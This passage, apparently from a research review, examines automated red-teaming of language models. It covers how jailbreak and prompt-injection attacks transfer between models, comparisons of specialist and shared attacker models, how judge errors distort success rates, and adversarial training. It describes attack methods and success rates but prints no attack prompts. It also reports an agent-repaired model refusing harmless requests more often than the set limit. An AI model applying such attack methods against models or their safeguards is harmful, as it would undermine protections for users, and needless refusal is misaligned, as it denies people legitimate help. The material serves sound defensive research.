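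Safety training weakens this explanation because it deliberately moves a model away from the common distribution on harmful requests, where $\varepsilon_2$ can then be large enough to make the bound useless. The researchers reply that $q$ can be any distribution close to both models on the prompts that matter, even the target's own. With such a $q$ the bound is useful again, but the shared training data no longer explains why the attacker's prompts overlap with the target's weaknesses. The explanation also doesn't show why GCG's prompts do so much better on Qwen than on Phi.

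### Text attacks and attacks on activations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, ask why text jailbreaks can transfer when attacks that change a model's internal activations usually don't. They start with two networks that always give the same output but represent their inputs differently. The first computes $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of input $x$. The second uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix that cancels when the two are multiplied.

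If an attacker changes the input, both outputs change by the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the internal representation, the first output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. These are equal only for particular combinations of $Q$, $w$ and $\delta$.

For a random rotation $Q$, the best attack on the first network has the wrong effect on the second half the time. The average size of its effect, relative to the original, is about

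$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where $H$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%.

Experiments on real models support the distinction. The team optimised soft prompts, which are strings of numbers fed directly into a language model in place of words. These could jailbreak the model they were made for but almost never worked on independently developed models. They did transfer between 13 versions of one small Llama model that the team had fine-tuned in different ways. The representations of those versions had cosine similarities above 0.9 (1 means they point in the same direction), compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

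This may also explain why the image jailbreaks in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* failed to transfer. The models in that study convert each image into internal activations through a separate adapter, and different adapters produce very different representations. An image therefore behaves more like a change to the activations than like text.

IRIS uses the refusal direction inside Llama-3 to choose the text of its suffixes, and those suffixes also work on other models. The other models receive only this text and compute their own representations of it.

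The theory helps explain why text attacks can transfer, but it is less useful for explaining why they often don't. In the mathematical example, both networks respond identically to every input, but real chat models do not. When Gupta and colleagues optimised a text suffix against two models that accept images and tried it on 14 others, its success rate could range from 0% to 100%. Transfer seemed better between models built on the same language model, but sharing one didn't guarantee success. The LAT version of Llama 3 is harder for the theory to explain. Because it is a fine-tuned copy, its representations are probably still close to the original's, yet none of the GCG prompts written for Llama 3 worked on it. Fine-tuning can apparently change how a model responds to a prompt without greatly changing how it represents text in general.

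### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Differences in capability between models, unlike similarity, might explain why transfer is easier in one direction than the other. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They removed the safety training from the 22 open models they used as attackers, so that the attackers' refusals wouldn't affect the results. The attackers used four methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 requests, with up to 25 attempts each. For each pair, the team kept the result of the best method.

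MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, served as the measure of capability. Attackers' average success rates rose almost linearly with their scores. The highest success rate against each target fell slowly as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, then dropped sharply once the target scored higher.

For each target $M$, they fitted the curve

$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}}=a_M+b_M\,\delta$$

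where $\delta$ is the capability gap, meaning the attacker's score minus the target's after both go through the same transformation as the success rate. The constant $a_M$ allows for differences in safety training. Each equal step in the gap multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If one step triples the odds, for example, an attacker that succeeds half the time will succeed 25% of the time after one step in the target's favour and 10% after two.

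These were all fresh attacks, so the study doesn't measure either kind of transfer. Its results do suggest that a shared attacker that stays the same will succeed less often as it faces more capable targets each year, even if it was never fitted to one model.

The trend is consistent with the replays in which prompts written for Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked better on weaker models. It may also help explain why the networks in Adaptive Instruction Composition transferred more easily from Llama-3-70B to the smaller Mistral than from Mistral to Llama.

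However, capability and safety training are hard to separate because newer models usually have more of both. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out when fitting the overall trend across targets. The hardened versions of Llama 3 show how much safety training alone can reduce attack success. PAIR's direct success rate was 25% on the original and 14%, 7% and 1% on the three hardened versions, although all four models are the same size and started from the same weights.

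Newer models can also be easier to attack. With random instructions, the Mixtral attacker in Adaptive Instruction Composition succeeded 18.3% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, twice its rate on the older Llama-3-70B. Fable 5.1 was less robust than Fable 5 in Franco's tests, although the attacker also changed, which weakens the comparison.

The largest exception comes from training the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues gave their attackers instructions and feedback but did not train them to attack. In *Climbing the Hill*, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to attack GPT-5.6-Terra and then had some success on six models it had never trained against. Its attacks were prompt injections, so its success rates can't be compared directly with those of Panfilov and colleagues, but the results show that a large gap in general capability doesn't by itself protect a target from a small attacker with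 the right training.

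## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Training can matter more to an attacker's success than its general capability, which makes target-specific and shared attackers hard to compare. If the target-specific attacker also had more training, more attempts or a more lenient judge, its higher success rate is weak evidence that specialising helped.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates: the rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must be a valid measurement. They liken the problem to a drug trial, where comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one can't show which is better, however many patients took part.

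### What to match

A direct test of the specialisation gap has to match several things:

- **Base model and method.** Both attackers should start from the same model and learn with the same algorithm and reward.
- **Training compute.** The shared attacker can get the budget of one specialist, or as much as all the specialists together. Either is defensible, but they answer different questions.
- **Queries to the target.** These need matching in training and in the attack. Costs vary enormously: on Llama-3-8B, Xu and colleagues measured between 889 and 444,005 tokens per request for 13 jailbreak methods.
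- **Attempts.** One attempt can mean a single message or a whole conversation, so the number of messages has to match too.
- **Requests and judge.** Both attackers should face the same requests, which neither saw in training, and the same judge.
- **Held-out targets.** Some targets, along with their close relatives, should be missing from the shared attacker's pool but have specialists of their own. Otherwise the test can't show how a shared attacker copes with a new model.

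Reinforcement learning varies from run to run, so each kind of attacker also needs several training runs. The precision of the comparison also depends on the number of requests. With 100 requests per attacker and success rates near 50%, the 95% interval on the difference between two attackers is about ±14 points if their requests are sampled independently. Using the same requests for both usually narrows the interval.

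No published comparison appears to meet all these conditions. These are some that come partway:

| Comparison | Held equal | Not equal |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and Sun's suffix generators (jailbreaks) | Base model, samples per request | 318 training requests for the specialist, 186 for the shared generator |
| RL-Hammer and Jailbreak-R1 (jailbreaks) | Target | Training method and much else |
| Yin and colleagues' extra stage on Muse-Spark (prompt injection) | Base model, test cases, attempts | Amount of training; the earlier attacker was not fully shared |
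| Bhatti and Vaddina (prompt injection) | Everything except knowledge of the target | No attacker training, and no new tasks in the test |

Guo and colleagues also gave Jailbreak-R1 extra training against a single target, either Llama-2-7B or Qwen2.5-7B. Success on that target rose only slightly, whereas the extra stage on Muse-Spark added 47 points. Guo and colleagues describe their extra training as limited, so the difference may be due as much to the amount of training as to the kind of attack.

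### The closest published test

*Not All Turns Matter*, which studies jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, comes closest to a fair test. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each of three targets, Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained one shared attacker on the first two, holding out Qwen2.5-7B. All the attackers started from the same 3-billion-parameter model and had one conversation of up to five turns per request.

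The table gives the specialisation gap in percentage points, averaged over three sets of requests. A positive number means the specialist did better.

| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B (held out) | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | +1.3 | −4.8 | −3.0 | −2.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | +0.5 | −9.0 | −5.2 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o, strict instructions | +3.8 | +4.0 | +1.0 | +2.9 |

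The shared attacker does better on average under two judges and worse under the third. The gaps are small, and this test can't show which kind of attacker is better.

The training reward also differed. It penalized the specialists for triggering refusals, but the researchers left this penalty out for the shared attacker because it harms transfer. Without the penalty, the specialists' average under the HarmBench classifier falls from 85.0% to 81.6%, and their deficit to the shared attacker grows from about 2 to 5.5 points.

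Qwen2.5-7B is also an easy held-out target. The shared attacker reached 90% against it, but attackers trained only on Llama or only on gpt-oss-20b reached about 87%, so training on a pool of targets added little.

The researchers' confidence intervals for the shared attacker on HarmBench were about ±3 to ±4 points. The intervals account for the choice of requests and the randomness of the conversations, but not for differences between training runs. The published figures also vary for the Llama specialist, whose success rate on the same set of requests is 84% in the main results and 75% in the transfer tests.

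### What judges count as success

The crudest judge is keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Irrelevant or harmless answers therefore pass, as happened with AdvPrompter. Keyword matching can also miss a real success when a reply opens with an apology and then gives the forbidden help.

A reply can also comply and still be useless. StrongREJECT, a judge that Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this by rating how specific and how convincing the reply is. With both ratings scaled from 0 to 1, the score is

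$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A vague reply therefore scores low even though the target didn't refuse. However, confident nonsense can be both specific and convincing, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the help would work.

Researchers disagree about whether a reply's instructions have to work for the reply to count as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers counted a reply as harmful if it showed willingness to comply, even if its instructions would fail. An attacker that gets many compliant but useless replies would score well by that standard and badly by one that requires instructions that work.

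### How often judges are wrong

The researchers behind *ATTCK-R* checked their jailbreak judge against 279 conversations labelled by two security researchers. It wrongly counted about 12% of failures as successes and missed about 15% of successes. With a false-positive rate $\alpha$, a false-negative rate $\beta$ and a true success rate $s$, the measured rate is

$$\hat s=(1-\beta)s+\alpha(1-s)$$

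They estimate the resulting error in the success rate at about 2.5 points in either direction. By this formula, the error is that small only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%, where the two kinds of error nearly cancel. An attacker that never succeeds would still have a measured success rate of 12%.

Human labels are an imperfect standard. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), which attacks models by fine-tuning them, a GPT-5-mini judge agreed with one person on 82% of 288 replies and with another on 81%. The two people agreed with each other only 76% of the time.

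Judges do much worse on difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges with human labels on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on replies from a larger Gemma model.

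These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary tests, because people labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But the flagged replies are the ones that determine a success rate, and the paper's counts suggest that people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful. (The accompanying percentages are the other way round, but the paper also says that low harm ratings were the most common.)

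Judge errors also depend on the target model. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a GPT judge's agreement with people was especially low for replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3, while Llama Guard flagged many harmless replies as unsafe.

### How a judge can create a gap

If a judge makes errors at the same rates for both attackers, it can't create a gap between them on a single attempt, but it shrinks any real gap. The measured gap is $(1-\alpha-\beta)$ times the true one, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the judge's two error rates. With the *ATTCK-R* rates, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 7.3.

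The judge creates a false gap between two attackers when its error rates differ between them. Suppose both attackers truly succeed 20% of the time, and the judge misses 15% of each one's successes. The specialist's failures are mostly plain refusals, and the judge wrongly counts 2% of these as successes. The shared attacker's failures are mostly rambling replies, and the judge makes the same mistake with 12% of these, so the shared attacker appears to succeed more often.

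- The specialist's measured rate is $0.85\times0.20+0.02\times0.80=18.6\%$.
- The shared attacker's is $0.85\times0.20+0.12\times0.80=26.6\%$.

The shared attacker now seems to lead by eight points. If researchers know the error rates for each attacker, they can recover the true rate:

$$s=\frac{\hat s-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

This requires people to label a sample of replies for every combination of attacker and target, including replies that the judge rejected.

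Repeated attempts can create much larger gaps. Suppose neither attacker ever succeeds, and the judge wrongly accepts 12% of failures. A specialist that has collapsed onto one prompt may get the same reply and the same verdict ten times, so its ASR@10 stays at about 12%. If the shared attacker gets ten different replies and the judge's errors are independent, its ASR@10 is $1-0.88^{10}$, or 72%. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but varied prompts still make at least one wrong acceptance more likely.

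*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, the attack that makes many random changes to a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N dropped from the strongest attack to the weakest when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that were truly harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

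*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* also shows this effect. On Opus 4.8, a panel of five judges confirmed 54.4% of the successes that the automatic scorer had flagged for TAP, but only 15.5% of those for PAIR. The confirmed counts imply that the scorer had given PAIR a success rate of about 49% and TAP about 16%. After the panel's review, PAIR's rate was 7.7% and TAP's was 8.5%. PAIR ran on fewer of the requests, but that is unlikely to explain why its 33-point lead disappeared.

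Using a panel of judges only partly solves the problem. Of all the attempts Franco's panel reviewed, GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found requests on which nearly all its judges agreed but were consistently wrong.

### Attackers that learn to please the judge

When a judge supplies the reward, training also rewards the attacker for prompts that the judge wrongly counts as successes. This could inflate the results in *Red-TTT*, which uses one classifier for part of both the reward and the final score, but its method still beat the control when an independent judge rescored some of the results. An attacker trained against one target could gain more from a judge's mistakes than a shared attacker, because it can learn which mistakes the judge makes on that target's style of reply.

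*Not All Turns Matter* used the HarmBench classifier as both the reward and the main judge. Switching the judge to GPT-4o lowered the shared attacker's average by 9 points and the specialists' by 4, so the specialists didn't depend more on the training judge than the shared attacker did here. But the shared attacker lost only 1 point under Llama Guard 4, so its 9-point drop might come from GPT-4o's stricter instructions.

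Changing the judge can also change the ranking of other methods. AutoDAN-Turbo beat Jailbreak-R1 by 41% to 26% on average under the HarmBench classifier, but lost by 32% to 36% under GPT-4o. The earlier disagreement between papers about which is stronger may therefore be partly due to the choice of judge. The final test should include at least one judge that was not used in training.

### When a shared attacker costs less

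Even a perfect measurement of the performance gap doesn't show which approach takes less compute. Suppose training a target-specific attacker takes 10 units of compute, training a shared one takes 50, and adapting the shared one to each target takes 2. For $n$ targets, the specific attackers take $10n$ units in total and the shared one takes $50+2n$. The specific attackers take slightly less compute for six targets (60 units against 62), but the shared one takes less from the seventh target on (64 against 70 at seven).

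These units are only illustrative. In *Not All Turns Matter*, the default training run was 130 steps, which took about four hours on four GPUs for one of the specialists. If the shared attacker took no longer to train than a specialist, it would use 10 units instead of 50 and save computing power from the second target on. GPT-Red used about as much computing power as a stage of training a production model, so it would need far more targets to save any.

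Frequent updates change the answer, but the direction depends on what can be reused. Take three targets that each go through four versions:

| Route | Cost |
|---|---|
| New specialist for every version | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| One shared attacker, adapted to every version | 50 + 12 × 2 = 74 |
| One specialist per target, adapted to later versions | 3 × 10 + 9 × 2 = 48 |
| New shared attacker for each round of updates, then adapted | 4 × 50 + 12 × 2 = 224 |

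Updates to the target models give the shared attacker an advantage if the alternative is to train every specialist from scratch. If an old specialist can also be adapted with 2 units, both approaches need the same amount for each update, and the shared attacker still needs fewer units in total only from the seventh target onward. The Muse-Spark result suggests that some updates may need no new training. If every round of updates makes the shared attacker obsolete, its extensive initial training has to be repeated each time.

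The calculation also assumes that training from scratch works. If only half of such runs succeed, independently of one another, a working specialist takes 20 units on average, and the shared route takes fewer units in total once there are three or more targets. If every run fails, as happened to Yin and colleagues on GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, more runs won't produce a specialist. The shared route then takes 52 units for a single target, provided the shared attacker has enough early success on that target to learn from.

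A shared attacker still isn't the only option. Training an attacker on a sequence of three increasingly robust targets, at 10 units per stage, would take 30 units. If the first two stages can serve as the starting point for every later target, $n$ targets take $20+10n$ units, and the shared attacker needs fewer units from the fourth target on.

### Why an average can hide the important failure

Comparing these costs is fair only if the attackers work equally well on the targets that matter, which an average success rate can't show. In Xu and colleagues' direct attacks, LLM-Adaptive nearly always succeeded on six models and almost never on the other four, so its 58% average describes none of them. CodeAttacker, another jailbreak method, averaged slightly less, at 55%, but never fell below 28% on any model. A developer whose newest model resembled the four resistant ones would learn much more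 from CodeAttacker.

Xu and colleagues propose a concentration index to capture this. If $a_i$ is the success rate on model $i$, the index is

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}\right)^2$$

The index equals 0.10 when success is the same on all ten models and 1 when it comes from only one. LLM-Adaptive scores 0.16 and CodeAttacker 0.11. The index measures how uneven success is, but LLM-Adaptive's score would be the same if it had failed on the four weakest models, so the index can't replace the individual results.

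Averages can also hide the benefit of specialising. *TROJail* (2025) trained four attackers for multi-turn jailbreaks, each against one model, and tested every attacker on all four models. The success rates below allow three attempts per request.

| Trained against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 87% | 71% | 88% | 82% |
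| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 92% | 68% | 93% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66% | 92% | 78% | 95% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 85% | 40% | 94% | 65% |

On Qwen and Mistral, the attacker trained on Gemma did as well as the specialists. The specialist beat the best attacker trained on another model by 14 points on Llama and by 7 on Gemma. Averaged over the four targets, the specialists' lead is only 5 points, because Qwen and Mistral were easy to attack and left little room for improvement. Each attacker was trained on a single target rather than shared across targets, so these results don't measure the specialisation gap, but averaging would hide that gap in the same way.

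The attacker trained on Gemma has the best average, but the one trained on Llama has a better worst case, at 71% compared with 66% for the Gemma-trained attacker. Readers can choose between them only because the researchers published results for every combination of attacker and target.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) is a good example of how to report jailbreak results. The researchers trained a new attacker for each combination of target and defence, gave results for each target with 95% intervals, and separated the 15 requests used in training from 85 new ones. The intervals can be wide. With fixed jailbreak templates, the success rate on gpt-oss-20b was 12.2% (95% interval 7.1% to 20.1%). A direct test of specialist against shared attackers would need the same details on each target for a specialist, an unchanged shared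 attacker and an adapted shared attacker.

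## Using generated attacks to strengthen models

Developers measure how often attacks succeed mainly to reduce their success rate. One way to do this is adversarial training, which trains the model on the attacks. The developer collects prompts that worked and pairs each with the response the model should have given. That is usually a refusal for a jailbreak, while for a prompt injection the model should ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these pairs, or uses reinforcement learning to reward it for resisting.

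If $\theta$ stands for the target's weights and $J_{M_\theta}(\phi)$ for an attacker's success rate against it, the ideal is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;J_{M_\theta}(\phi)$$

Training a model against generated attacks is an optimization problem with two nested parts. The inner part finds the best attacker for the current model, and the outer part changes the model to lower that attacker's success rate. Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so developers use the best attackers they have. They also have to train the model on harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would reduce the attacker's success rate to zero.

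The choice of attacker determines which weaknesses the training repairs. Suppose model 1 has weaknesses A and B, and model 2 has B and C. An attacker trained against model 1 supplies examples of A and B. Training model 2 on those examples would repair B but not C. An attacker trained against both models could supply examples of all three. But if it produces only attacks that exploit B, because those work on both models, its examples would be less useful to model 1 than those from the attacker trained against model 1 alone.

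OpenAI argues that a single attacker with a wide range of attacks is practical because a developer can use a lot of computing power to train a model against it without building many specialised attackers.

### Active Attacks

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, repaired the target several times during the attacker's training. As in Kwon and colleagues' tests, the attacker made up its own requests, and any toxic reply counted as a success. Each round has three steps:

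1. The attacker trains against the target, and the method saves the prompts that work.
2. The target writes refusals to all the prompts saved so far, under an instruction to refuse, and trains on them.
3. The attacker returns to its original weights and starts again on the repaired target.

The old attacks now earn little reward, so the attacker has to look for new ones. Restarting it from its original weights keeps it from repeating its previous approach. The variety of the attacks levelled off after about five rounds. With a GFlowNet as the attacker, the repairs added 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of training.

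The team trained a final attacker to imitate the prompts from every round and used 1,024 of its prompts to fine-tune the target. They then tested the fine-tuned target against attacks from several methods. On average across four small open models, 99.71% of the attacks failed, compared with 91.00% when the fine-tuning prompts came from an ordinary GFlowNet and 39.59% with no extra training.

These averages include attacks from the method that supplied the training prompts, which helps that method's score. Testing attacks from each of the two GFlowNet versions on models trained with the other avoids this problem. Attacks from the ordinary version succeeded 0.07% of the time on models trained with Active Attacks, while attacks from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time on models trained with the ordinary version.

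Yun and colleagues also attacked one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and used the prompts they found to fine-tune nine other models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The last column shows the average result for those nine models.

| Source of the training prompts | Defence rate, attacked model | Defence rate, nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker, given examples | 49.2% | 75.3% |
| REINFORCE | 87.7% | 72.7% |
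| PPO with a novelty reward | 88.5% | 74.4% |
| GFlowNet | 89.3% | 76.6% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.3% | 98.6% |

Prompts from the three ordinary reinforcement-learning methods protected the attacked model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 38 to 40 points better than the untrained attacker's prompts did. On the other nine models, they were hardly any better, as would be expected if those attackers had mostly found weaknesses particular to that model.

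With Active Attacks, the defence rate on the nine models ranged from 97.49% to 99.35%. Its prompts also came from attacking a single model, so an attacker can produce data that helps many models without attacking many targets. The variety of the attacks seems to matter more than the number of targets.

The transfer test may have been fairly easy, though. After training on the untrained attacker's prompts, Gemma-3-4B had a defence rate of 44% in the main test and 85% in this one. The attacks in the two tests must have differed, probably because the transfer test's attackers had trained against Qwen instead of Gemma. If so, the 98.6% average shows that the nine models resist attacks made for Qwen, but not that each would resist a new attacker trained against it.

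Scores on six general tests, including MMLU and a set of school maths problems, stayed about the same after the training. None of these tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, though training on refusals is more likely to increase those refusals than to lower the test scores.

### Training attacker and target together

Active Attacks alternates between long periods of attacking and short repairs, whereas in self-play the attacker and defender learn at the same time. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to play both roles in a jailbreak game. The model writes an attack, then answers it as the defender, and a separate judge model decides which side won.

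They treat this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and prove a guarantee about its equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, $\phi^*$ for the attacker and $\theta^*$ for the defender, that neither side can improve on by changing its own. The argument is short. The defender could always switch to refusing everything, which would cut the attacker's success rate to zero. Since switching can't improve the defender's result at equilibrium, the success rate there must already be zero. The attacker can't gain by switching either, so

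$$J_{M_{\theta^*}}(\phi)\;\le\;J_{M_{\theta^*}}(\phi^*)=0\qquad\text{for every attacker }\phi$$

In practice, the guarantee is weak. Training may never reach an equilibrium, and "success" means whatever the judge counts as success. A model that refuses everything also satisfies the formula, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the defender is still useful.

The experiments are better evidence for the method. Liu and colleagues found that self-play attackers produced more varied attacks than attackers trained against a fixed target. They also found that self-play defenders became more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker.

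OpenAI found the same advantage when training defenders against direct prompt injection. It compared three kinds of attacker: an untrained model, an untrained model with a tool for testing its attacks on the defender, and a model that learned to attack through self-play. On held-out tests, the defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust.

Self-play can still leave gaps in the defender's training if the attacker comes to rely on a few tricks, as Bullwinkel and colleagues saw when they trained the attacker and defender together. The defender then gets little practice against other attacks.

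### GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red, its shared attacker for prompt injection, to write attacks for the reinforcement-learning stage of GPT-5.6's training. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker in the same way for its production models since GPT-5.2.

To test whether GPT-5.6 had learned to resist more than the attacks it saw in training, OpenAI ranked a collection of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained it on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. OpenAI also held out one dataset from each type of task, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, depending on the test set.

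In another test, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's replica of the indirect prompt-injection contest, and could try them on the model first. Its average success rate was below 4% per attempt, but a persistent attacker would do better. If attempts were independent, a 4% average would allow a success rate of up to $1-0.96^{10}$, or about 34%, over ten attempts.

OpenAI also replayed the attacks that people had written for the original contest. None worked on GPT-5.6, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success.

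On direct injections, resistance improved most against a class of attack that GPT-Red had discovered during its own training. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. But training on a type of attack would probably help most against that type.

### A small attacker against the same family

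OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a family of three models, with Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper option and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an August update to the card gave separate prompt-injection results for each model. These results look very different from those of Yin and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker against Luna and then Terra after OpenAI had finished both models. Both sets of results measure indirect prompt injection.

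| Model | Average success, OpenAI's tests | ASR@10, Yin and colleagues' attacker | Did that attacker train on this model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 7.3% | No |
| Terra | 3.32% | 45.0% | Yes |
| Luna | 2.94% | 93.8% | Yes |

Having ten attempts doesn't explain the difference, because the small attacker still succeeded 69.6% of the time on Luna and 18.3% on Terra with one attempt. The order of the models is also reversed. Luna had the best result in OpenAI's tests, by a small margin, but was by far the easiest of the three for Yin and colleagues to attack.

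OpenAI's descriptions leave unclear whether Luna and Terra were both trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so we can't conclude that this training failed to protect them. Its research paper refers to "GPT-5.6" without distinguishing the three models. In its announcement, OpenAI says it builds GPT-Red into the training of its production models, but it credits that training specifically for the robustness of Sol. OpenAI tested all three models, but that doesn't mean it trained them in the same way.

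If all three models had the same training, the results would be strong evidence that resisting one powerful shared attacker doesn't protect a model against a much smaller attacker that specialises in that model. If only Sol had the full training, the results would be consistent with the training working, because Sol resisted the small attacker best. That evidence would still be incomplete, because Yin and colleagues never trained their attacker against Sol.

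The tests also differ in their tasks and in how long the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning time probably isn't the main cause, because Terra remained vulnerable at high effort. The clearest difference is that Yin and colleagues trained their attacker against the finished Luna and Terra models. GPT-Red could test its attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but it wasn't retrained against that model during the tests.

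### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

A test with a fixed set of attacks, or a fixed attacker $\phi_0$, measures only one value inside the maximum that matters:

$$J_{M_\theta}(\phi_0)\;\le\;\max_\phi\,J_{M_\theta}(\phi)$$

Apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge, a fixed test can underestimate a model's vulnerability but can't overestimate it. Adversarial training can widen the gap between measured and actual vulnerability. It directly lowers measured vulnerability, but actual vulnerability falls only if the training also helps against attacks the developer didn't include.

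In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

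In a similar comparison, Yin and colleagues found that a standard fixed prompt-injection attack never worked on Luna or Terra in AgentDojo, while the attackers trained against those models reached an ASR@10 of 72.5% on Luna and 29.9% on Terra. On AgentDyn, the fixed attack succeeded 3.6% of the time against the SecOPD defence, compared with 49.0% for a single attempt by the attacker trained against Terra. A developer who had used only the fixed attack would have thought Luna, Terra and SecOPD were nearly immune.

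The contest attacks that OpenAI replayed on GPT-5.6 have the same limitation, because people wrote them for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that models trained on limited collections of attacks can overfit to them and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

This is a good reason for developers to train or adapt an attacker against the finished model before release, even if a shared attacker supplied the training data. If the attacker has no early success on that model, its failure is only weak evidence of safety.

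### Anvil and the cost of stronger safeguards

*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anthropic's Anvil, announced in November 2026, which uses Claude both to search for jailbreaks and to design better safeguards. Many of Anvil's targets are classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and replies, so a successful attack has to get past them as well as the chat model.

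A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that an automated red-teaming system outperformed people at finding jailbreaks related to biological weapons. The company didn't name the system, but the results match those it later published for Anvil. The comparison paired eight questions from Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, with three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

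The Chinese news report *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (智东西, 2026) gives further figures. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. In cybersecurity tests, Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between 0.5 and 3.5 hours for each. It needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200.

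The last comparison is the least reliable, because the number of requests before a first discovery depends heavily on luck. The biology result is stronger, although 24 combinations of the same eight questions amount to fewer than 24 independent tests. All these comparisons are between Anvil and people, so they don't show whether Anvil would do better or worse than an attacker trained for one model.

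Designing the safeguards is the other half of the job, and an experiment inspired by Anvil shows one of the costs. Skye and Eam gave GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to repair a version of Gemma 4 12B that had lost its safety training. The agent wrote its own training conversations and tested dozens of versions. They then compared three models on held-out questions:

| Model | Gave harmful help | Refused harmless requests |
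|---|---|---|
| Google's official release | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Safety training removed | 70.9% | 0% |
| Repaired by the agent | 0.2% | 7.2% |

The repaired model gave harmful help less often than Google's own version but refused harmless requests three times as often. That refusal rate exceeded the limit Skye and Eam had set in advance, which was five points above the rate of the model without safety training. The agent had stayed within the limit on the questions it used for development, so over-refusal also needs testing on new questions.

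### Ranking the jailbreaks an attacker finds

An attack success rate gives every success the same weight. A developer with thousands of working jailbreaks also needs to know which ones to fix first. When it redeployed Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score adds up four ratings:

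- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different hacking tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

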